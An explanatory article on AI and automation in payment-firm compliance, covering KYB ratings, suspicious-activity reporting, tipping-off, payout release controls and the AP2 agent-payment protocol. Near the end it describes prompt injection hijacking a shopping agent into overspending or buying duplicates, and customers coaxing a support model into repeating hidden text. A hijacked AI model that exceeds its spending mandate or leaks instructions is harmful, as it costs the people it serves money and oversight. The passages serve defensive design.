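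**Changing the level of checks** is the decision firms are most likely to overlook. In their review, Nie and colleagues describe ratings that stayed the same for years because nobody updated the customer's profile, and they cite a backlog of outdated profiles at a UK bank. Software that recalculates ratings every week fixes this but can let a rating drift. Suppose customers above 50 get closer checks, and one customer's score falls from 60 to 48 in six steps of two points. No single step looks important, but together they end the closer checks. The approver should therefore see the current score beside the score at the last human review, with the events that explain the difference.

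Raising a customer's risk rating also needs evidence, because the customer may have to produce its documents again and wait longer for its money. Nie and colleagues warn that profiling models can penalise customers too heavily for their location or occupation. If a higher rating rests mainly on where the owners come from, the approver should ask what the company itself has done.

**Ending the relationship** does more damage than refusing the same company at the start. The espresso company now has undelivered orders, money in its balance and buyers who may want refunds. Article 21 will require a firm to terminate if it can no longer carry out due diligence, so the approver cannot always choose to keep the customer, but somebody still has to plan what happens to the money. A standard exit routine that closes the account and pays out the balance could break the law, because a US firm must freeze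 the balance if company Y proves to be blocked. The exit screen should show the result of a fresh ownership check before anyone can release funds.

### When senior management must approve

Article 34 of the EU's AML Regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires firms to take enhanced measures in higher-risk cases, in proportion to the risk. These "may include" getting senior management's approval to begin or continue the relationship, asking for more information about the source of the money, and monitoring the customer more closely. The article is more flexible than firms often assume when they send every high-risk customer to senior management. For many high-risk shops, closer monitoring will probably reduce the risk more than an extra approval.

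Firms have no such choice with politically exposed persons, because Article 42 of the Regulation requires senior management to approve any occasional transaction for them and any decision to start or continue a business relationship with them. National laws under the current directive already require approval for business relationships. The firm must also find out where the person's wealth and the funds come from, and keep monitoring the relationship closely.

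A firm that follows the purpose of Article 42 will treat a politically exposed beneficial owner as a reason to obtain senior approval. The article refers to relationships *with* politically exposed persons, and a company is legally separate from its owners, but it would be risky to conclude that a minister's wholly owned company needs no such approval.

The Regulation's definition of senior management includes not only the board but also officers and employees who know the firm's money-laundering risks well enough and are senior enough to take decisions that affect them. A head of compliance could qualify, but an analyst with a high approval limit probably would not. The definition also rules out delegating the approval to an AI agent, however thoroughly it has analysed the customer's file.

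Senior approval is required for "continuing" a business relationship as well as "establishing" one. If the espresso company's owner wins an election in the company's third year as a customer, the file needs senior approval then. Software can watch for the change and prepare the case, but it should not treat the analyst's original approval as still sufficient.

### The shop that nobody hears from

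When a payment firm wrongly accepts a front company, buyers can lose their money, the firm can have to cover refunds, and criminals can use the account to move funds. The firm sees much of this damage, but it has hardly any record of the harm from wrongly refusing an honest company, because that company never becomes a customer and its lost sales appear in the company's own accounts.

Good figures on wrongful refusals are scarce. OFSI reports that uncertainty about the UK's control test can lead firms to leave contracts or avoid new relationships, a practice called de-risking. Because its evidence was anecdotal, OFSI issued a call for evidence, which closed in April 2026. Mondaq's *Sanctions Regimes* describes the outcome as still awaited. In the EU, AMLA's draft due diligence standards, which Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, aim to limit financial exclusion and unwarranted de-risking.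 The relevant passage concerns people who cannot produce ordinary identity documents, such as refugees and homeless people, so it offers little to a company with complicated ownership, though it may help a refugee who trades alone.

Automatic refusal is especially unfair because fronts are rare, so honest companies can make up most of those flagged. Suppose 10,000 companies apply in a year and 100 of them are fronts. Software flags 90 of the fronts and 5% of the 9,900 honest companies (495). If every flagged company were refused, about 85% of those turned away would be honest.

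Reviewing each of the 585 flagged files for half an hour would take about 293 hours and cost $17,550 at $60 an hour. If reviewers approve 400 of the honest companies among them and each earns the firm $300 a year, the firm gains $120,000 in the first year. It would lose some of that if reviewers also approved a few front companies, so it should start the customers they approve on low limits.

A refusal does more harm when the business has fewer alternatives. A shop that one processor rejects can apply to another and may be trading a week later. But if several processors buy the same adverse media data, each could mistake the shop's director for the same namesake and count earlier refusals against the shop. An online shop that can't take card payments at all may have to close.

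A firm could measure these errors by giving a random sample of refused files to a second reviewer who does not see the software's recommendation, and counting how many that reviewer would have accepted. It can't measure them from the customers it accepted. Complaints are a less reliable measure than the second review, because many small companies won't challenge a refusal and some will never learn that it was based on an article about somebody else.

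## Monitoring alerts and reports of suspicion

A customer that passes its KYB checks can still give the firm reason for concern later. Suppose the espresso company has sold about $30,000 of machines a month since it joined. In its ninth month it takes $210,000, much of it in round amounts from cards issued by one foreign bank, and the firm's monitoring software raises an alert.

An analyst reviewing a sanctions alert has to find out whether two records describe the same person, and a date of birth can often show this, but no single document settles a monitoring alert. The business that triggered it may have won a contract to supply hotels, or its owner may be running stolen cards through the shop. The payment firm sees the payments but not the goods leaving the warehouse, so it must decide on the evidence it has.

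US firms must report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect a crime, even if they can't prove it. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales described suspicion as thinking there is "a possibility, which is more than fanciful", and added that a vague feeling of unease is not enough. A case that is probably innocent can therefore still call for a report, so a model's estimate of a 30% chance of laundering is not a reason to close the alert. But the score doesn't amount to suspicion until somebody can name the facts behind it.

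"Reason to suspect" is an objective test, so a firm can break the law by overlooking facts in its own files. Arguing that only the software had read those facts would be a poor defence.

### From alert to decision

Work on an alert usually begins with triage, a quick search for an ordinary explanation such as holiday sales. If the search finds none, an analyst opens a case, studies the customer's file and payment history, and may ask the customer for invoices. The case ends with a suspicious activity report (SAR) or a decision not to file one. AI can prepare nearly all of this, including a draft of the SAR.

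| | US money services business | UK payment firm | EU payment firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The firm; federal rules do not name a person | The nominated officer, an individual who must consider each internal report | The firm, through the compliance officer who sends the report |
| Smallest amount | Usually $2,000 | None | None |
| Deadline | 30 calendar days after initial detection | As soon as practicable | Promptly |
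| The payment meanwhile | No automatic duty to stop it | The firm should ask for consent before handling suspected criminal property; the National Crime Agency has seven working days to refuse | The firm holds it until it has reported, and may proceed if the authority does not object within three working days |
| Status | In force | In force | The three-day rule applies from 10 July 2027; the current directive already requires prompt reports |

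US banks work to a higher minimum, generally $5,000, and get up to 60 days if they cannot identify a suspect.

According to the manual US bank examiners use, the time limit for filing a SAR runs from when the firm knows, or has reason to suspect, that the activity meets the reporting criteria. An alert alone does not trigger it, but the firm must review alerts without delay. Suppose a language model writes on 7 December that the espresso company's payments fit a known laundering pattern and recommends a SAR, and nobody opens the file until January. A supervisor could argue that the firm had reason to suspect in December, so it is safer to count from the model's recommendation, which makes the deadline 6 January.

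In the United States, too, filing a report of suspicion should be reserved for a person. A later correction may not undo a report's effect on the customer it names. Software that filed whenever it was unsure would also make useful reports harder to find among weak ones. The same person should decide whether to close a case without filing, because a wrong closure lets the customer carry on unobserved. There is more room to automate triage.

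### When the firm does not file

In questions and answers on SARs published in October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies stated that US rules do not require a firm to document a decision not to report. If a firm chooses to document the decision, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complicated case may deserve more.

This answer is sensible because a language model can now write a three-page memo on every closed alert at almost no cost, and a weak reason is hard to spot in a long memo. For the espresso company, a useful note might read: "Sales rose because the shop now supplies a hotel chain. Contract and three delivery notes checked. A. Novak, 9 December." If software closed the alert, the firm should also store the model version and the data it used. FinCEN doesn't ask for this, but without it nobody can find the other alerts that a faulty version closed.

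According to the same document, payments close to $10,000, the level at which US firms must report cash transactions, do not by themselves require a SAR. The firm needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report, so it shouldn't let software draft a SAR for every $9,500 deposit. A firm also doesn't have to review a customer separately after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued, provided its ordinary risk-based monitoring would detect that.

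EU firms will have less freedom, because Article 77 of the AML Regulation requires them to record each assessment of a possibly suspicious transaction, including the information they considered and the result, whether or not they report the transaction. A firm working in both markets would do best to write the short note every time.

### Which alerts software may close

AMLA (2026) consulted on draft guidelines for ongoing monitoring from 3 June to 3 September. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms should automatically close only cases that, after automated analysis, do not indicate suspicious or unusual activity or any other material risk of money laundering or terrorist financing.

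The word "unusual" makes this stricter than it first appears, because most monitoring alerts are triggered by something unusual. Software could close an alert on a toy shop's December sales if they match every previous December, because the sales are then not unusual. The espresso company's jump to $210,000 is still unusual even after the hotel contract has explained it, so on a literal reading a person has to close that alert. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, made a related objection to the draft's treatment of unusual transactions, noting that the AML Regulation requires firms to report suspicion and that many unusual things have nothing to do with crime. That is true of reporting, but having a person look at an unusual payment is a much smaller step than reporting it.

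The condition is also partly circular, because the tool that closes the alert performs the analysis that permits the closure. The condition limits what the tool can close only if the firm tests that analysis on cases with known answers. The draft calls for regular testing, and for a documented transition and validation when a firm materially changes its monitoring logic or methods. Firms must also be able to explain the role, functioning and outputs of their tools to the authorities. Owning an AI system does not by itself prove that monitoring works.

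Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, reports that AMLA published the final version of these guidelines on 2 December 2026. His article is about ownership data and does not discuss automatic closing, so a firm should check the final wording on automatic closing before relying on the June condition.

Under the final text, firms should use company registries and public databases to detect changes of ownership, which may trigger a review of the customer. Where a firm has to verify information, the customer's word alone is not enough. An AI agent that emails the espresso company and closes the alert based only on its reply about hotels has therefore not verified the information.

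### A test of language models at triage

How far a firm can trust the automated analysis depends on how often it is wrong. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested this on artificial data because banks rarely share real data. A statistical model fitted to the records of a bank, Spar Nord, generated their main data set of over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. They trained on the earliest 70% of alerts, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the rest.

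Each system had to choose whether to dismiss an alert, keep monitoring or escalate it to an investigator. One language model was given only the alert and the payments. Another also retrieved policy documents, customer details and similar past cases, and had to cite them. The full system added counterfactual checks, which alter or remove a fact to see whether the recommendation changes.

| System | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Citation validity |
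|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – |
| Machine learning on summary figures | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – |
| Machine learning on the payment network | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Full system | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

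Precision here is the share of escalations that were justified, and recall the share of suspicious alerts escalated. F1 combines the two into a single figure that is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The full system's F1 score is 2 × 0.53 × 0.75 / 1.28, or 0.62. PR-AUC measures how well a system ranks alerts before anyone chooses a cut-off. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall, and PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the share of alerts that are suspicious.

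By F1 and PR-AUC the full system wins easily. But F1 treats a wasted investigation and a missed crime as equally important, and a firm that wants to close alerts automatically cannot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are suspicious and each system keeps the precision and recall in the table. The rules escalate about 433 alerts and catch 78 of the suspicious ones. The full system escalates about 142 and catches 75. It saves some 290 investigations for three more misses, which is an excellent bargain if people still look at the remaining alerts, only later. If software closes them instead, up to 25 suspicious cases disappear. (Some would fall into the "keep monitoring" group, whose size Torres and colleagues do not report.)

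The 0.98 for citation validity is only the share of cited evidence labels that exist in the material the system retrieved. A separate program sends back any answer with an invented label, so the design should produce a score near 1. A stricter measure, evidence support, checks whether the cited item contains the names and figures in the sentence that cites it. The full system scored 0.88 on this measure, so about one sentence in eight failed.

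Neither measure shows that the decision is right. The same system that scored 0.98 for its citations was wrong in 47% of its escalations and failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. In the espresso case, a memo might cite the genuine hotel contract, payment history and firm policy on seasonal sales, and recommend closing the alert. It would still be wrong if it left out that the hotel belongs to the shop owner's husband and has been shut since spring, and checking the citations would not reveal the omission. The answer format that Torres and colleagues use helps a little, because the model must list contradicting or missing evidence separately. An investigator should read that list first.

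The study has limits. Torres and colleagues do not name the language models they used. They also give no error ranges, so the difference in recall between 0.73 and 0.75 could be chance. In addition, they had to translate the data's labels into the three outcomes. They recommend first testing such a system on a firm's own past alerts, without letting it act, and keeping human approval when it goes live.

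### Whether firms should have to use AI, or be free to

The payment industry feared that AMLA would push firms towards these tools. In *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, a trade body, asks AMLA to separate a duty to *consider* advanced tools from a duty to *adopt* them. A small firm with simple business might do as well with rules and manual checks. The request is reasonable, and the results above give it some support, since plain rules missed the fewest suspicious alerts, though they also raised many false ones.

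The association accepts that a firm should understand and challenge a supplier's tool, including its main assumptions and limits, but not that it should need the source code or training data. This seems right too, because a firm learns more by running 300 known cases through a tool than by reading its code. But a supplier's written explanation isn't enough. When Torres and colleagues removed a key piece of evidence, the full system scored only 0.76 on whether its citations and reasoning adjusted as they should, so an explanation can read well without being the reason for the decision. The contract should let the firm run its own tests and require the supplier to tell it when the model changes.

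If the supplier does the monitoring itself, the firm may have more duties. Under draft guidelines that AMLA published on 26 November 2026, firms should in principle treat outsourced transaction monitoring as critical and aim to notify their supervisor 28 working days before it starts, according to Arthur Cox's *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026). The consultation on the draft runs until 26 February 2027.

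The association's other main request concerns when firms must check transactions. It worries that the draft could require a check before payment wherever a firm is technically able to stop the payment. Most payment firms check transactions mainly after carrying them out, because holding each alerted payment would delay many honest ones and some patterns only show up over weeks. Checking afterwards is fine for the espresso company's first odd sales, but from July 2027 Article 71 of the AML Regulation will require the firm to hold any transaction it suspects, including the next payout once an analyst has become suspicious, until it has reported the suspicion. A firm that monitors afterwards therefore needs a fast way to stop later payments.

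The association also wanted AMLA to drop a passage on using monitoring to detect sanctions evasion, arguing that the Regulation does not require it. According to Abbott Pugh, the final guidelines still call for monitoring to detect evasion through intermediaries and ownership structures.

Privacy First asked AMLA to prohibit automated risk profiling in the fight against crime, by companies as well as public authorities. It cites a June 2026 Amnesty International report that calls for a ban on systems that profile potential offenders, and a Dutch state commission that urged the government in May to stop data-driven profiling for fraud and crime. It also cites a Dutch audit office study that found no evidence that banks' anti-money-laundering work is effective, and says the Dutch bank ING has acknowledged widespread discrimination.

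Firms should take the evidence of discrimination seriously and compare alert and closure rates across groups of customers, but the evidence is weaker support for a complete ban. The commission's advice was addressed to the government, and Privacy First extends it to companies on the ground that they perform a public task. A ban would also leave the duty to monitor in place. Staff would then have to choose by hand which of millions of payments to examine, and their biases would be harder to measure than a model's. Privacy First concedes that large firms may need automated systems, though it doubts the value of their output.

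### What a support agent may know

The espresso company's owner will soon ask why her payout is late, and an AI support agent may be the first to answer. That answer must comply with the ban on tipping off, which forbids letting a customer learn of a report or investigation.

US law forbids a firm to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a SAR, or to disclose any information that would reveal one. In the UK, staff who disclose a report or an investigation commit a crime punishable by up to two years in prison if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. From July 2027, Article 73 of the EU's AML Regulation will forbid a firm to disclose even that it is assessing a customer's transactions for suspicion, whether or not it later files a report.

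The best protection is to keep the information from the support agent altogether. An instruction never to mention a SAR is much weaker, since a persistent customer may get a language model to repeat text it was given. Torres and colleagues filter evidence by access rights before any text reaches their model, and the same method works here. The support agent can see that a payout is delayed and which documents the firm has requested. It should have no access to alerts, case notes, risk scores or draft reports, and it shouldn't share a memory with the agent that prepares them.

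An agent with no information about an investigation can still reveal it by answering differently. If it explains every ordinary delay in detail and replies "I can't discuss this" only when the compliance team has placed a hold, anyone who gets that reply can work out why. The firm should use the same neutral message for many routine delays as well. If 1,000 customers a month receive it and only 20 of them are under investigation, the message reveals very little. The firm should not have the agent invent a technical fault, because a false reason is unfair to an honest customer and will look bad if the case reaches a court.

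A person on the compliance team should approve any question that comes out of an open case, because the question can reveal what prompted it. "Please send the contract with your new buyer" is ordinary due diligence, but "Why do your customers all use cards from one bank?" would show the owner which pattern the software found and what to change next month.

Missing paperwork is easier to discuss than a suspicion. AMLA's June draft would let a firm temporarily suspend or restrict transactions when it cannot get updated customer information, and the support agent can truthfully name the missing document. The Electronic Money Association objected that the draft set no time limit on the suspension. If the firm also has a suspicion, a business owner who sends the document and finds her money still held will guess that there was another reason. A trained employee should take over the conversation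 before then. The firm should also limit the detail in its automatic status messages, since a merchant's own AI agent can ask about a payout every hour and record when the answer changes.

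## Releasing settlements and payouts

Most payouts raise no suspicion, and shops expect them on the promised day. A payment firm may send thousands at once, so a mistake at release can cost far more than a mistake in one customer's file. How much the firm has to check before release depends on what it can undo afterwards, which differs between payment systems.

### When the money is gone

| System | When the transfer becomes final | What can happen afterwards |
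|---|---|---|
| Large-value, such as Fedwire in the US | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first | The sender can ask for the money back, or sue |
| Instant, such as FedNow in the US | Within seconds, at any hour | The sender can ask for the money back, and the recipient can usually refuse |
| Batch, such as ACH in the US | When the operator settles the batch, on the same day or a later one | The sender can order a reversal within five banking days, but only for errors such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient |
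| Card scheme, such as Visa | The banks usually settle within days of the sale | The buyer can dispute the sale for months, and a successful dispute leads to a new transfer in the other direction |

A "recall" on the first two systems is only a request. An ACH reversal is stronger because the scheme's rules entitle the sender to make one, but it may recover nothing if the recipient has emptied the account. Batches also leave some time before payments become final. If the firm approves a file at 11:00 and its bank passes it on at 14:00, the firm can normally pull a payment out during those three hours.

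A check prevents a loss only if it finishes before the firm loses control of the money. Confirming a new bank account by telephone can take half a day, so on an instant or large-value system the firm has to call before release. Even with a batch, releasing first and hoping the shop answers by 14:00 is risky. The firm also has to check amounts, duplicates, available funds and the approver's authority before release. Checks that only improve future runs, such as sampling old payouts for patterns, can wait.

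Card disputes are an exception to this scheme because the firm pays out while buyers can still dispute a charge. It covers that risk by making new customers wait longer for payouts or by holding back part of the shop's balance as a reserve.

### A payout run for 4,000 shops

Suppose a payment firm owes 4,000 shops a total of $6.2 million this morning, among them the company that sells espresso machines.

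The firm reconciles its sales records with the card networks' reports and the money that has reached its bank account. If a network's money is late and the firm pays the shops anyway, it is lending to them. A $2,000 gap may be one missing refund or the first sign of a faulty data import, so somebody has to explain it before the payout run continues.

**Computing net amounts.** The sales come to $6,700,000. The firm subtracts $210,000 of refunds, $40,000 of disputed sales, $190,000 in fees and $60,000 for reserves, which leaves $6,200,000. The espresso company sold $9,000 of machines, took one back for $700 and owes $300 in fees, so it is due $8,000. An ordinary program should do this arithmetic. It needs a rule for shops whose refunds exceed their sales, because if it drops the minus sign, it will pay a shop that owes the firm money.

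**Detect exceptions.** The AI flags 12 shops, due $93,000 in total, whose bank accounts have changed since their last payout. A program can find these changes by comparing each account number with the one the firm last paid. The AI is more useful for finding related events and details, such as a password reset an hour before the change or a new account in another country. The firm should use the program's comparison to decide which payouts to hold, so if the program finds 15 changes and the AI has flagged only 12, the firm holds all 15.

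**Approve.** The approver sees something like this:

| On the screen | In this run | What it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Total owed, from the ledger | $6,200,000 to 4,000 shops | A payout file that doesn't match the firm's books |
| Total to release, read from the payout file itself | $6,107,000 to 3,988 shops | Wrong amounts, duplicates and missing shops |
| Total on hold | $93,000 for 12 shops | A hold that the file has ignored |
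| Same weekday last week | $6,050,000 to 3,941 shops | A sudden jump |
| Largest payout | $84,000 to a furniture shop that usually gets $70,000 to $90,000 | An extra zero |
| Each changed account | Old and new account, time of change, who requested it | A thief redirecting a payout |

The first three rows add up, as they must. But they would still add up if the $8,000 meant for the espresso company went to a thief, so the approver also needs the last row and should open a few ordinary payouts to check that they match the stored accounts. The authority matrix calls for two approvers because $6.1 million exceeds the limit for a single employee.

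The 3,988 payouts go out while the other 12 are held, because holding the entire run would delay thousands of shops over a problem with a dozen payouts. If the bank doesn't answer the release request, the software must check whether the file arrived before sending it again, or it may pay every shop twice.

The firm matches the bank's confirmations against its payout file. Some payouts will come back, for example because a shop has closed its account. That money returns to the shop's balance, and if the shop supplies a new account, the firm has to check that change too.

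### Telephoning the twelve

An employee now calls each of the 12 shops on a number that was in the file before the change. The separate channel matters because the most likely thief has got into the shop's email or its login at the payment firm, and can therefore answer a confirmation email, click a link in the dashboard and reply convincingly to an AI support agent's questions. A number supplied with the request is no safer, nor is an incoming call from someone who says he is the owner. If the shop's number also changed last week, the employee should use an older one or reach a director some other way.

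Suppose nine shops confirm, two don't answer, and the owner of the espresso company has never heard of the new account. The firm releases $70,000 to the nine and keeps $15,000 on hold for the two. It restores the espresso company's old account, locks the login and looks for other shops that have recently switched to the thief's account. Then it pays the owner her $8,000.

At ten minutes a call, this costs about $120 in wages. The average held payout is $7,750, far above the $250 at which changed details are worth reviewing under the earlier formula. The AI can draft the call notes, but only the employee should be able to mark a change as confirmed. Otherwise a message reading "we already confirmed this by phone" might be enough to release the money.

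### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on some interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them the whole outstanding principal, about $894 million, three years before the loan was due. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), repeats trial judge Jesse Furman's account of the facts almost word for word.

Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a newer one, and Revlon had decided to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. The easiest and perhaps only way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff would then direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account from which no money leaves the bank.

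Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, under a procedure it called "six-eye". A maker entered the details, a checker verified them, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor in India and handled only Citibank's business.

Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default. To keep the principal inside, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". Furman found that the maker had filled in only the "principal" field, and that the checker and the manager also believed this was enough. Given the label, it was an easy mistake. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning looked right because it gave no amount and the interest was supposed to leave.

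The three could have caught the error without understanding Flexcube better if they had seen the difference between the money Citibank had received and the money about to go out. Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest, so the difference was roughly $894 million.

Citibank discovered the transfer the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned it, but others refused. They had a strong motive to keep the money, because the loan was then trading at 20% to 30% of its face value and they had just been repaid in full. In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it under a New York rule that protects creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a debt. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

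The court then refused the lenders' request to have a larger group of its judges review the decision. In December all ten remaining creditors agreed to return the $504 million they still held, according to American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory*. Recovery took more than two years, even though Citibank had a good legal claim and solvent opponents who were easy to find. A payment firm that sends $8,000 to a thief also has a good legal claim, but its opponent is neither solvent nor easy to find.

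The notices that Citibank sent with the money weakened its case. Lowenstein Sandler (2021), a law firm, reports Furman's observation that the wires went through a rigorous check, while the industry generally lacked such controls on payment notices. A clear notice that differs from the amount received can alert the recipient to a mistake, which strengthens the sender's claim. An inexpensive precaution for a payment firm is to prepare each shop's notice from the ledger instead of the payout file, so that the notice doesn't repeat an error in the file.

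### Eighty-one trillion dollars

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, traces the error to four small payments for an escrow account in Brazil. A sanctions filter had stopped them in March. Staff soon cleared the alert, but the payments remained stuck, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

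A second official checked the entry and approved it to post the next morning. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed that the bank's account balances looked wrong, and Citigroup reversed the entry some hours later.

No money left the bank in Citigroup's $81 trillion error. Citigroup told Estrada (2025), for *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, that nobody could have executed a payment of that size, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. The claim about size is easy to believe, since $81 trillion is far more than any bank has, but that reassurance wouldn't apply to a smaller error. In another case, a Citigroup employee pasted an account number into the amount field and created a credit of about $6 billion, which the bank found on the next business day,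 according to The Washington Times (2025).

The Irish Times also reports that Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. Former regulators and risk managers considered that unusual, though banks don't have to report near misses, so nobody can properly compare one bank's total with another's.

Citigroup's answer is to replace manual work with automated controls. That would help here, because a program could easily reject an amount billions of times larger than the order behind it. It would have helped less with Revlon, where Flexcube followed its settings exactly. A program that filled in the same single field would also have sent the $894 million.

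### Why a third approver may add almost nothing

Suppose each approver catches 80% of errors. If three approvers really worked independently, they would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of them, or 0.8%. But suppose that in one error out of ten the screen itself is misleading, so that everyone who relies on it reaches the same wrong conclusion. With m for that share, d for the share of other errors each person catches and n for the number of approvers, the share of errors that get through is

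m + (1 − m) × (1 − d)ⁿ

| Who checks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One approver | 28% |
| Two approvers with the same screen | 13.6% |
| Three approvers with the same screen | 10.7% |
| Two approvers with the same screen, then one person who checks the account balances | 2.7% |

The last row assumes that the balance check catches 80% of the remaining errors. No number of extra approvers looking at the same screen can bring the figure below 10%. The employee who found the $81 trillion error was looking at balances, where it was obvious, and wasn't necessarily more careful than the two people who missed it.

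AI can create the same weakness. If an agent summarizes the payout run and both approvers read only the summary, a false sentence in it misleads them both. In the run above, one approver could compare the payout file with the ledger while the other compares a sample of payouts with the shops' stored accounts. Neither should need the agent's summary to do so. The system must also ensure that the bank receives the exact file they approved.

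The drawback of splitting the work this way is that only one person looks for each kind of error. It is probably still the better use of two people when the most expensive failures in a run come from shared data or settings.

### When nobody can look first

Many shops want their money on a Saturday night, and instant payment systems can deliver it then. No employee can inspect each of these payouts. Sanctions screening for instant payments has its own rules, but for other risks, a firm has to make its decisions before the payment is created.

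Limits are the simplest substitute. A person decides in advance how much the software may send per payout, per shop and per day, and any request above a limit waits for an approver. The cumulative cap works here too. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation similarly lets payers ask their bank or payment firm to set a maximum per day or per payment.

A limit doesn't help much when the first payout to a stolen account falls within it. The firm can also delay payments to new payees, for example by blocking instant payouts to a changed account until after the telephone call and a 24-hour wait. The delay has to come before the firm submits the payment, because an instant payment system processes orders immediately. The delay will annoy shops, so the firm should tell them about it when they enter the new account.

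Since October 2025, payers' banks and payment firms in the euro area have also had to offer to check the recipient's name against the account number before the payer authorises a transfer. Business payers may opt out when they submit many payments together. A firm that opts out for its regular payout file should still run the check on changed accounts. A match doesn't replace the call, because a thief may have opened an account in the shop's name.

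Prefunding caps the damage even if the firm's own software fails. Suppose the firm expects to send $400,000 in instant payouts over a weekend. It moves $450,000 into a separate account with no overdraft and gives the software access to nothing else. If a bug causes the software's limits to fail, the bank will still refuse any payment that exceeds the balance. Automatic refills from the firm's main account would remove this protection, and an operations team may well add them for convenience after the money runs out one weekend. Each refill should therefore need an approver.

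The last substitute is a stop switch, which blocks all further releases, including those already in the queue, but does not recover money already sent. If the software sends one $500 payout per second and an employee needs ten minutes to notice a fault, $300,000 will have gone out before anyone uses the switch. An automatic trigger is faster, and could respond to a sudden rise in returned payments or in payouts to accounts the firm has never paid. With the $50,000 cap from the earlier example, the software would stop after 100 seconds even if no one used the switch. The AI agent may be allowed to use the switch, but restarting should take two people, at least one of whom should know why the software stopped.

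### Permission to spend, signed in advance

An employee sets the limits for a payment firm's software, but when a customer's own AI agent does the shopping, the customer sets them, and the firm needs some proof of what they were. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide that proof in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, for standardisation.

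AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. The customer has to approve them on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model.

Suppose a café owner wants one of the espresso company's machines. In AP2's direct mode, her agent fills the basket, and she sees the exact machine and its $1,150 price before she approves. In the autonomous mode, she instead approves conditions, such as buying either of two models from this shop by Friday for at most $1,200, which creates an "open" mandate. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the merchant and the payment companies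 check the closed mandate against the open one.

| | Direct mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Item | She approves it | The agent chooses among the items she allowed |
| Price | She approves it | The agent may accept any price within her range |
| Seller | She approves it | The agent chooses from her list, if the mandate contains one |
| Timing | She approves the purchase when it happens | The agent chooses, until the mandate expires |

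Direct mode meets the definition of approval used here because a person allows a specific action. An open mandate is closer to a limit fixed in advance. If a rule or the firm's own matrix reserves a payment for a person, her signature on the open mandate isn't enough. But the merchant or the company that supplies the payment details can return an error that brings her back to approve the final purchase. Her mandate also doesn't determine whether the payment firm may do business with the merchant, since the firm is responsible for its own KYB and sanctions checks.

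AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page or in a message takes control of a language model. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. A hijacked agent might still buy the worse machine for $1,200 with valid signatures throughout.

The agent might also try to buy two when it has permission to buy one. AP2 forbids an agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, unless the mandate allows repeat purchases. But AP2 assigns this duty to the non-deterministic part of the agent, which hostile text can hijack. It only suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent signs it, and it allows payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't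 require them to. If the agent breaks the rule and nobody else checks, three purchases of $1,200 could pass under a permission for one. A payment firm in this position should reject overlapping purchases by default.

For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* can cap the total spent and the number of payments, but these caps work only if someone tracks the payments already made. An expiry time is recommended but optional. Without one, a forgotten mandate could stay usable long after the café has its machine, so a cautious firm would refuse open mandates that never expire.

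The customer's signature can mean different things in AP2. In one of its two models, she signs the mandate with her own credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, and everyone else trusts that company to have shown her the terms. The second signature proves that the provider vouches for her consent, which is weaker evidence if the provider's own software is at fault.

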